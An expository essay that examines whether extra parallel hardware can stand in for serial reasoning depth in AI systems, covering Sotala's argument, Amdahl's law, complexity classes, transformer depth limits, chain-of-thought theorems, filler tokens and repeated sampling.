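# Whether parallel compute can substitute for deeper reasoning in AI systems

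## The argument that more parallel hardware makes a mind smarter

Parallel computing is the use of many processors at the same time on one piece of work. It accounts for much of the growth in computing power since about 2004, and modern artificial intelligence depends on it almost completely. A faster processor lets a program complete more successive steps in a given time, while additional processors let it carry out more steps at once. Some work, such as a long proof or a plan in which each move depends on the last, must be done largely in sequence. Giving an AI system ten times as many processors might therefore improve its thinking, or it might only let the system do ten times as much thinking of the same kind at once.

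Until about 2004, computers' scores on two standard benchmark suites for single-threaded programs, which do their steps one after another, rose by more than 50% a year, enough for a factor of 100 in roughly a decade, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The gains then shrank because clock frequency, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, had stalled. Higher frequencies demand more power, and chips already used about as much as made economic sense. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows that the number of transistors kept growing exponentially, but the additional transistors go into more cores, or processors on one chip. Rupp attributes the modest gains that remain on single-threaded benchmarks mainly to compilers that find parallelism in the code automatically.

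AI is an extreme case of this trend. It runs mostly on GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was heading for a total of about 1.44 million. AI researchers also replaced recurrent networks, which work through a text one item after another, with designs that process all of it in parallel, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*.

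### Sotala's argument and its premises

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what might give a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, an edge over a human one. Faster serial hardware is the easy case: a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thought every year. Parallel hardware is harder to assess, and Sotala gives it two paragraphs. Their premises are these:

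1. Computing power now grows mostly by becoming more parallel.
2. The human brain works in a massively parallel fashion, so general intelligence must involve at least some highly parallel algorithms.
3. Extra parallel power would let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once.
4. It would also let the mind take more things into account in a decision, much as a larger working memory (the small store of items that a person can hold in mind at one time) would.
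5. Brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species.

From these Sotala concludes that more parallel power could make a mind generally more intelligent.

Sotala words the argument cautiously, writing that the extra power "could provide something like" a greater working memory and that brain size "seems to" correlate with intelligence. Sotala also grants that more processors may add little speed, since any part of a task that must run in order limits the speed-up (Amdahl's law). The paper's conclusion leaves open how far digital minds could realise any of their potential advantages. An earlier version, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010), made the stronger claim that the parallel nature of the brain "implies that general intelligence does parallelize well". Two years later, Sotala referred only to "at least some" parallel algorithms.

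That retreat looks right, because the brain may be parallel for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the reason in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts has online as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second, so a brain has to do many things at once to do anything quickly. Anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. This is good evidence that recognising a face parallelises well, but much weaker evidence about an hour's work on a proof, which has room for some 360,000 sequential steps at the same rate. Bostrom also points out that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science do not parallelise easily, and he expects that the brain would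 do many mental tasks far better if it could add fast serial processing to its parallel pattern-matching.

The legal philosopher John Danaher had raised a similar doubt in 2013, in a commentary on Sotala's paper for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He was examining what he called the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that future AI would have decisive advantages over humans. Predictions of runaway self-improvement and many arguments that AI could end in catastrophe rely on that thesis. Parallel hardware supports it only for tasks that can be split up, and Danaher remarked that perhaps not all the operations of intelligence can be. He gave no example and did not pursue the point, but it concerns the weakest part of the argument. The brain shows that some of intelligence is parallel, but the conclusion holds only if extra processors help with whatever limits the mind, which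 could be one of the serial parts.

A mind also has to be able to use the processors it gets. Sotala's discussion lists improved parallel power among the advantages that depend, to differing degrees, on how easy minds are to understand and modify. Sotala's later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues that giving a simulated brain more RAM would not be enough to enlarge its working memory. People may differ in working memory because some are better at telling relevant information from irrelevant, which would make working memory more a matter of software than of hardware.

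### How a language model computes

Sotala wrote about minds in general, when there was little to test the argument on. Now there are language models, programs that take in a text and assign probabilities to what comes next. They read and write in tokens, each about the length of a short word. Nearly all use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list, and a small network then reworks each list separately. The hardware does this for all the tokens of a question at once. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass, which ends with the model outputting one new token. The program appends that token to the text and starts the next pass.

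Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only through a token the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore describes the transformer as capable of vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation, except when it uses a chain of thought. A chain of thought is text that the model writes step by step before it answers, with each token depending on those before it.

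Brown-Cohen and colleagues also put numbers on the limit. They break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, and count the longest path on which each operation has to wait for the one before. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the product, which takes 2 steps.
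- Each neuron in the next layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which takes 3.

The depth is 9. A network can grow much wider and still be shallow. If each hidden layer had 4,096 neurons instead of four, the number of multiplications between the two layers would rise from 16 to almost 17 million. The depth would rise only to 29, because adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds.

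In real models, too, depth grows much more slowly than size. For Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that one pass is at most 4,490 steps deep in the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps in the larger model. Adding layers increases depth much more, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise treats the depth between written tokens as proportional to the number of layers. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 steps on a text of 256,000 tokens. That figure comes from an automatic tool, whose bounds are somewhat looser than those worked out by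 hand, so it does not show that depth has doubled.

A chain of thought gets past the limit on dependent steps in a single pass by running many passes in order, one for each token. If the largest Gemma 3 model writes a thousand tokens, the longest sequence of dependent steps can run to more than 11 million. A thousand copies that write one token each do a comparable amount of work, but none of them gets beyond 11,662 dependent steps.

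### Breadth, serial depth and substitution

A system's *breadth* is the number of lines of reasoning or computation it runs at the same time. Its *serial depth* is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The thousand copies have much more breadth than the single copy that writes a thousand tokens, but much less serial depth.

Engineers can add breadth to an AI system in three places. One is inside the forward pass, where a model with wider layers does more calculations for every token. Adding hardware alone does not widen a model, because its designers set the width before training. They have to train a new model with wider layers, which is a concrete example of Sotala's caveat about modifiable minds.

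Running the same model many times on the same question is a far easier way to add breadth. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a hundred runs produce a hundred different chains of thought. No run has access to the others, and a person or program has to choose among the answers at the end.

Breadth can also come from agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and can exchange messages with each other. This comes closest to what Sotala later imagined as parallel streams of attention, in which a main process keeps track of the overall question and starts a subprocess for each possibility worth looking into. Human organisations, an older case of breadth, can gain some parallel speed by adding people, as Sotala observed in 2012, but they cannot gain serial speed that way, and they lose efficiency as they grow.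 Teams of agents rarely provide breadth alone, because when one agent has to wait for another's result, their work forms a single, longer chain.

Breadth *substitutes* for serial depth on a task if adding breadth, with serial depth held fixed, gives the same success as adding depth. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku, the puzzle in which each digit may appear only once in every row, column and box. In an easy puzzle, many blanks don't depend on one another, so separate processors can fill them in at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

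Processors could technically get around this by trying every combination of digits in parallel and keeping the one that fits. Ten blanks with two candidates each give 1,024 combinations, few enough to check easily, but thirty such blanks give over a billion. So it matters how much breadth it takes to replace a given amount of depth, as well as whether the replacement is possible at all.

Much of the published evidence does not account for whether serial depth stays fixed. Liu and colleagues complain that studies of how AI improves with scale commonly report the size of a model as one number and the computation it used as another. Neither number separates width from depth, so if a model with ten times the computation does better, the improvement may come from width, depth, or both.

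### Sooner, more, or better

"More parallel hardware makes a mind smarter" can mean three different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest version of the argument is that parallel hardware produces the same result sooner. If a hundred copies of a model each read ten pages of a thousand-page file, the job takes less wall-clock time (the time from start to finish, regardless of the number of processors), but the reading is no better than one copy could do alone. Sotala instead argues that extra processors may allow a larger problem to be solved in more detail, even where they cannot finish a problem faster.

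A stronger claim is that the system solves more problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt. If it makes twenty independent attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one is correct. If some test can identify a correct attempt, the system will usually solve the problem, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

The strongest claim is that more parallel hardware improves the thoughts themselves. A single line of reasoning becomes more likely to succeed because it takes in more considerations or has more computation behind every step. *Quality of thought* here means how good a single line of reasoning is, measured where possible by the chance of success on one attempt. Yudkowsky's *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes a related distinction between the returns on faster thought, which has more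 serial depth, and the returns on more thought in parallel.

Sotala's conclusion could mean either of these. The paper adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a system that achieves more of its goals by making twenty attempts is more intelligent. The premise about trains of thought is then nearly enough to support the conclusion on its own, provided the system can recognise a good result. The premises about working memory and brain size point to a stronger claim. A person taking an intelligence test normally gives one answer to each question, so if larger brains do score better because they are more parallel, the parallelism must improve that one answer.

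## What extra processors can speed up and what must be done in order

Sotala conceded that more processors may add little speed when part of a task has to run in order. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made that point in 1967, and Amdahl's law puts a number on it. Suppose a fraction *f* of a job splits evenly among any number of processors, while the rest has to run on one. With *n* processors, the job gets faster by a factor of

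1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 95 of those hours can be divided evenly among any number of processors. Ten processors finish it in 14.5 hours, a speedup of about 6.9. A thousand finish it in about 5.1 hours, a speedup of about 19.6. Adding more processors can't raise the speedup above 20, because the other five hours of work must be done in order.

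John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger job on it. The owner of the thousand processors could make the parallel part a thousand times larger and still wait 100 hours, five for the serial part and 95 for the rest. One processor would need 95,005 hours for that job, so the speedup is 950. Gustafson's group had measured speedups of over 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

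The two results are compatible because Amdahl asked how soon a fixed job would finish, while Gustafson asked how large a job would fit into a fixed time. Sotala makes the same point as Gustafson in remarking that extra processors may let a mind solve a larger problem in more detail. This holds only if the serial part stays about the same size as the problem grows. In a weather simulation, covering a larger area adds calculations that can run side by side, but forecasting further ahead adds time steps that each need the result of the one before. Lengthening a proof is usually more like extending the forecast, because the added steps depend on earlier ones.

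### Total work and serial depth

Few computations divide neatly into a part that splits perfectly and a part that doesn't split at all. Usually some steps wait for others and many do not. Two numbers then matter: the total work *W*, which is the number of steps altogether, and the serial depth *D*. With *p* processors the time can't be less than *W*/*p*, since each processor does one step at a time, and it can't be less than *D* either. In 1974 the computer scientist Richard Brent showed that *p* processors never need more than

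*D* + (*W* − *D*)/*p*

steps, if one ignores the time they spend passing data to each other. To see why, sort the steps into *D* rounds, so that each step needs results only from earlier rounds. A round of *w* steps takes *p* processors a time of at most 1 + (*w* − 1)/*p*, and adding this up over all the rounds gives the bound. The bound is never more than twice the larger of the two minimums, so work and depth together come close to fixing how much a given method can gain from more hardware.

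Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. With a running total, each addition has to wait for the one before it. But the order of the additions doesn't affect the sum, so processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, until one number is left after ten rounds. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth, or the number of steps that must be done in order, drops to 10. By Brent's bound, 32 processors need at most 41 steps. With 512 processors it takes ten, and adding more doesn't make it faster.

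Depth is therefore a property of a method, and someone may always find a shallower method for the same problem. Nobody has found one for the circuit value problem. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each take one or two bits (zeros or ones) and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The problem is to work out the last gate's output from the circuit and its input bits. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate once its inputs are known. If the longest path runs through a million gates, this takes a million rounds, however many processors are used.

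A tree can help if the circuit is narrow enough. Suppose the circuit is a long line of stages, each passing a single bit to the next. A stage can then do only four things: keep the bit, flip it, always pass on 0 or always pass on 1. Two successive stages together also do one of those four things, so processors can merge the stages in pairs, just as they added the numbers, before they know which bit comes in. If more bits pass between stages, each stage becomes a larger table, which doubles in size with every additional bit. Ten bits require 1,024 rows and 100 bits require about 10³⁰, so this way of replacing depth with breadth is practical only when few bits pass between stages.

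### P, NC and threshold circuits

Complexity theorists express the difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NC, which *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines by steps and processors. A problem is in P if one processor can solve it in a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NC if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a polylogarithmic number of steps, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the *logarithm* of the length. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so its square is about 400 and its cube about 8,000. The number of processors can be much larger, since even the square of a million is a trillion.

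Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. No one knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. Circuit value is complete for P, which means that a fast parallel method can rewrite any problem in P as a circuit to evaluate. If circuit value were in NC, everything in P would be too, but most theorists believe that circuit value is not in NC. A problem is *inherently serial* if this belief implies that no reasonable number of processors can solve it in few steps.

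Theorists mostly study neural networks using threshold circuits, which add another kind of gate, the majority gate. It outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, similar to a neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The table lists the circuit classes that matter for language models. All of them allow a polynomial number of gates, and each class contains the ones above it, leaving aside some technical conditions.

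| Class | Circuits | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Are all the bits 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Is the number of 1s even? |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs; depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length | What order results from a long list of reshuffles of five objects? |
| NC, which equals TC | Depth grows with some fixed power of the logarithm | Is there a route between two points of a network? |
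| P | Any depth | What does this circuit output? |

Theorists have proved that TC0 contains more than AC0. They have not proved that any class further down contains more than TC0.

### What a transformer can do with and without a chain of thought

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. Researchers used this to prove that a transformer answering without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tightened the limit to AC0 for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do.

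A long enough chain of thought removes the limit. Li and colleagues prove that with *T* written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. One can picture each new token as recording the value of one gate, after attention retrieves the values of that gate's inputs. A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough to solve any problem in P. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can still solve only problems in AC0.

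These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on four tasks, some with a chain of thought, some without, and some with additional hints but no chain. One task was modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), which is in TC0. The three others were supposed to need serial computation:

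- composing permutations, which means following a list of reshuffles to the final order;
- iterated squaring, in which one squares a number over and over and keeps only the remainder each time;
- the circuit value problem.

On the three serial tasks, transformers without a chain of thought either needed many layers or failed. With one, they succeeded once they had slightly more than a minimal number of layers. Modular addition behaved differently, as the theory predicts. One layer was enough for its simplest case, telling odd from even.

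The three tasks differ in how serial they are. Two reshuffles combine into one, so processors can merge a long list of them in pairs, and doubling the list's length adds only one round. That puts the composition of permutations in NC. It is hard only for circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the list, so a model that fails at reshuffling without a chain of thought needs only somewhat more layers. Iterated squaring is a better candidate for a task that must be done in order. Cryptographers rely on a version of it for time-lock puzzles, which should take about as long to solve with a million processors as with one. Circuit value is the strongest candidate, because it is complete for P.

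### How long the chain has to be

Writing a chain of thought takes time and money, so it would be useful to know how short one can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower limits for a simplified transformer in which each attention head, a unit that fetches information from elsewhere in the text, fetches it from exactly one position. The main example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The natural chain goes through the string and writes down the parity so far after each bit. The paper proves that the chain has to grow in proportion to the string, so it can't be made much shorter than this.

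Amiri and colleagues' proof shows that if the chain is much shorter than the input, someone can fix a small share of the input bits so that every attention head attends to the wrong positions and the remaining bits no longer affect the model's output. This doesn't rule out a short chain for checking whether all the bits are 1, because a single 0 decides the answer. But parity depends on each bit even when all the others are known, so a short chain can't compute it. The same method shows that multiplication, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network need chains whose length is at least proportional to the size of the problem. They also give chains close to this minimum length for all four problems.

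Unlike most results in this area, these bounds don't rest on any unproved conjecture, but they do assume the simplified attention. The heads of a real transformer can average over many positions at once, which in principle lets some transformers compute parity without a chain of thought. In practice, training doesn't find these transformers for long strings. Amiri and colleagues adopt Hahn and Rofin's explanation that a transformer needs very precisely tuned weights to represent a function whose answer flips when any bit flips, and that training tends to miss those weights. A chain of thought breaks the function into small steps that don't have this sensitivity to every bit.

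Their experiments fit this. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with either the full chain or only every second step, every third step, or fewer. The models succeeded only if the chain kept at least about every third step. Two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the string's length.

Parity is highly parallel, since a tree that combines bits in pairs can compute it for 500 bits in nine rounds. So a chain of thought can help a great deal even on a problem that isn't inherently serial, because it makes the task easier to learn. Better results with longer chains therefore don't prove that a problem needed depth. Today's training methods may just be bad at finding the wide, shallow solution.

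### Filler tokens

Researchers can use filler tokens to separate the effect of having more tokens from the effect of writing something on them. Filler tokens have no content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. All the dots are known in advance, so the hardware can process them together with the question in one pass. A thousand dots give the model a thousand more positions at which every layer can calculate, but the path from question to answer still goes through the same layers, so filler adds parallel computation but almost no serial depth. Since filler only makes the input longer, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and any polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC0.

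The extra parallel computation from filler dots could still help with problems within TC0. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a model has to consider 161,700 combinations. The checks are independent, so in principle the model could do them in parallel at different dots. Dots don't help in the same way when a task has to carry an intermediate result forward, because they can't pass a higher layer's result to a lower layer at a later position. When Amiri and colleagues gave their transformers dots instead of running parities, performance improved much less, even with many more dots than bits.

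A transformer with dots and a transformer with a real chain can have the same number of tokens, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of their number. On parity, most of the benefit came from the content, although the training problem described above probably accounts for part of that result.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In July 2025 Liu and colleagues turned these theorems into a general claim about AI, the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, progress on many important problems, such as reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems develop, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not, and they assume that P contains problems outside TC. Since TC equals NC, this is the same assumption most theorists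 make about circuit value.

Liu and colleagues' simplest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so eight small rules describe the whole system. Yet with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation. They conclude that finding the value of a cell in row *N* requires simulating all the rows before it, "without shortcuts".

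That is slightly too strong. In Rule 110, a cell's value ten steps later depends only on 21 cells of the current row, so a program with a table of about two million entries can jump ten rows at a time. But to jump twenty rows, the table needs about two trillion entries. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that making a network exponentially wider can often make it shallower, but they count such networks as inefficient because nobody could store or train them.

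More realistic cases follow the same pattern. Billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls can imitate any computer, so predicting many moving bodies accurately is at least as hard as running an arbitrary program. Video prediction has the same difficulty when objects disappear from view. A model that keeps track of every hidden ball only has to move each one forward a little to predict the next frame, but a model that has lost track has to work through every collision since the balls disappeared. Liu and colleagues prove that good choices also require serial computation in certain Markov decision problems, where each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

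They then sort types of AI model by whether they can solve inherently serial problems in general. The types that can are recurrent networks, transformers with a chain of thought, and looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. Ordinary feedforward networks, transformers that answer in one pass, and state-space models such as Mamba cannot. Neither can diffusion models, even though they start from random noise and refine it in many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside a diffusion model is limited to TC0, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many refinement steps. So a process that runs for a long time doesn't necessarily have much usable serial depth.

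If the hypothesis is right, running more trains of thought can make a mind smarter only up to a limit, however much hardware is available. A thousand copies of a one-pass model amount to a wider circuit of about the same depth. If each copy is confined to TC0, so is any polynomial number of copies combined by a simple vote. On some problems, one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones.

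### From the theorems to real reasoning

All of this assumes that P and NC differ, which no one had proved by early December 2026, although AI systems settled several other famous questions in complexity theory that autumn. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result concerns polynomials that are easy to define but hard to compute, and it doesn't bear on whether computation can run in parallel. It is also unknown whether TC0 is smaller than NC1.

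Another result from the same week gives an idea of how far off a proof is. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication contains a lower bound on the number of gates needed to tell whether a list has duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a circuit for this needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, where *n* is the length of the list and *a* is some positive constant. Earlier bounds for unrestricted circuits on comparable problems were only proportional to *n*. Proving that a problem is outside NC would require ruling out every shallow circuit whose number of gates is *n*², *n*³ or any other fixed power of *n*.

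Long acceptance is no guarantee that such an assumption is true. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of conditions, each naming up to three variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed around 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(ε*n*) steps for some fixed ε above zero, so that each additional variable multiplies the time by at least some constant factor. The new algorithms need only

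2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain. The O stands for a constant factor, and the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. OpenAI also had its proof confirmed in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

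The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is not evidence that P and NC are equal, because the hypothesis was about how much total work a problem takes. It was also less secure than its wide use suggests. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Williams had long doubted it in public and felt "vindicated". Brunner and colleagues show that many of the lower bounds that rested on it survive almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Still, the refutation is a reason to be somewhat less than certain that P and NC differ.

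The refutation also shows that a theorem about growing inputs may have little bearing on inputs of any real size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large an input must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. In the most favourable case for 3SAT, with as many conditions as variables, that took about 2^33,858 conditions, which Majdoddin's improvements reduced to about 2^420. Even the lower figure far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 2^266. Similarly, if someone proved that P equals NC, the parallel methods might be useless for any problem people have.

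Conversely, a problem outside NC may be easy to speed up at the sizes that matter. Computing one cell in the thousandth row of Rule 110 takes about a million cell updates on one processor, but only a thousand rounds on two thousand processors. That is a thousandfold speedup on a problem theorists regard as inherently serial. Their assumption rules out solving it in a polylogarithmic number of steps, but a speedup can be useful without going that far.

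A transformer's fixed depth can still be large. One pass of the largest Gemma 3 model is bounded at 11,662 dependent operations, which doesn't rule out evaluating a circuit twenty gates deep. The theorems guarantee only that, if the standard assumptions hold, the model must fail on some problems as they get longer. They don't give the length at which it fails, and parity shows that training may fail at much shorter lengths than those where limited depth makes failure unavoidable.

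Liu and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps in their argument. First, their claims concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances in practice. Easy Sudoku puzzles are an example, and a mathematics exam may be another if most of its questions need only a few dependent steps. Second, an approximate answer may be enough. A planning system can look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, which limits the depth it needs. A coarser question can also be much easier than an exact one. For example, testing whether a number is prime takes polynomial time, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding a number's factors on an ordinary computer.

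These gaps weaken the Serial Scaling Hypothesis most on the tasks that matter most for Sotala's argument. The case for Rule 110 and colliding balls is strong, because asking for their exact state after many steps is asking for the result of a long computation. "Mathematical question answering" is a much looser category. A question can describe a circuit and ask for its output, so in the worst case it is as hard as circuit value, but few people ask such questions. Complexity theory can't determine how many dependent steps a typical proof, diagnosis or business plan needs.

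The hypothesis may not apply to some of the hardest reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that for problems beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation rather than the order in which it must be done. 3SAT is presumably such a problem. Processors can check combinations side by side, as with the digits in a Sudoku, until there are too many to check. Looking for a proof or a working program can be a similar search, where the answer is hard to find but easy to check, and extra processors can at least make more attempts.

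## Many independent attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to give an AI system more trains of thought is repeated sampling, in which one model makes many separate attempts at the same question. The attempts can run at the same time, so with enough hardware a thousand take little longer than one. Repeated sampling doesn't increase serial depth, so any gain comes from the number of attempts.

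### The coverage formula

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. If *p* is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts give only about a 1% chance. As a rule of thumb, the odds become good once the number of attempts reaches 1/*p*.

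The formula also shows how many attempts it takes to make up for missing serial depth. Suppose a problem needs more dependent steps than one attempt has room for, so the model has to guess 20 yes-or-no intermediate results. It will guess all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts, and each additional guess doubles the number of attempts needed. Many failures have nothing to do with missing depth, though. If a model has room for the whole calculation but makes a slip in three attempts out of four, ten attempts bring coverage to 94%.

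*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each bug, at least one fix passed the project's tests for 56% of them, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more of the bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

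Even a tiny model, Pythia-160M, solved 57% of the competition problems in MATH at least once when it had 10,000 attempts at each, up from 0.27% with a single attempt. Only the final answer counted, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the gain. A working program is much harder to produce by luck, and none of the Pythia models solved a single programming contest problem from CodeContests in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

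### Why coverage rises more slowly on a mixed set

The formula applies to one problem at a time. It overestimates coverage when *p* is the average success rate across a set of problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses the model's success rate on each problem to calculate the true figure, which is 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten attempts rarely help on those.

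*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when problems differ in difficulty, the formula with an average rate always gives an upper limit on the share solved. The gap can be large. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is 50%, and the formula predicts that ten attempts will leave one problem in 1,024 unsolved. Ten attempts actually leave one in 11 unsolved, nearly all of them problems with low success rates.

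In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how coverage grows with repeated attempts at many hard problems. On any single problem, each additional attempt cuts the chance that all attempts fail by the same factor. Across the whole set, the easy problems are solved early and the nearly impossible ones remain, so the unsolved share can shrink only as a power of the number of attempts, *k*^(−*b*). They prove that this happens when the number of problems with success rates near zero also follows a power law. If *b* is 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts as the last.

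Forecasting coverage is risky because a problem that a model fails in all of 100 attempts may have a success rate of one in a thousand, or of zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that testing more problems doesn't remove that uncertainty. Any forecast beyond the number of attempts made therefore relies on an assumption about the hardest problems.

Current models show the same slowdown. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. Its three-attempt success rate was therefore 62%, below the 76% predicted by the simple formula. With only 29 tasks, the gap could partly be chance, but the model solved ten of the 18 tasks on every attempt, which fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Newer models may also gain less from repeated attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen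 and colleagues (2026) split a fixed token budget among ten attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that the benefit was generally smaller for newer models.

Coverage and the quality of reasoning can move in opposite directions, so higher coverage doesn't imply better reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training can raise the chance of success on one attempt while lowering coverage at 256 attempts, presumably because the model settles on fewer approaches.

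### Recognising a right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the attempts. A user needs one answer, so something has to choose among the attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing the solution, and the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

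The gap also appears with few attempts. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a screen. With eight attempts, always picking the best one would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single attempt. Picking the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points, because the right spot often came up only once or twice.

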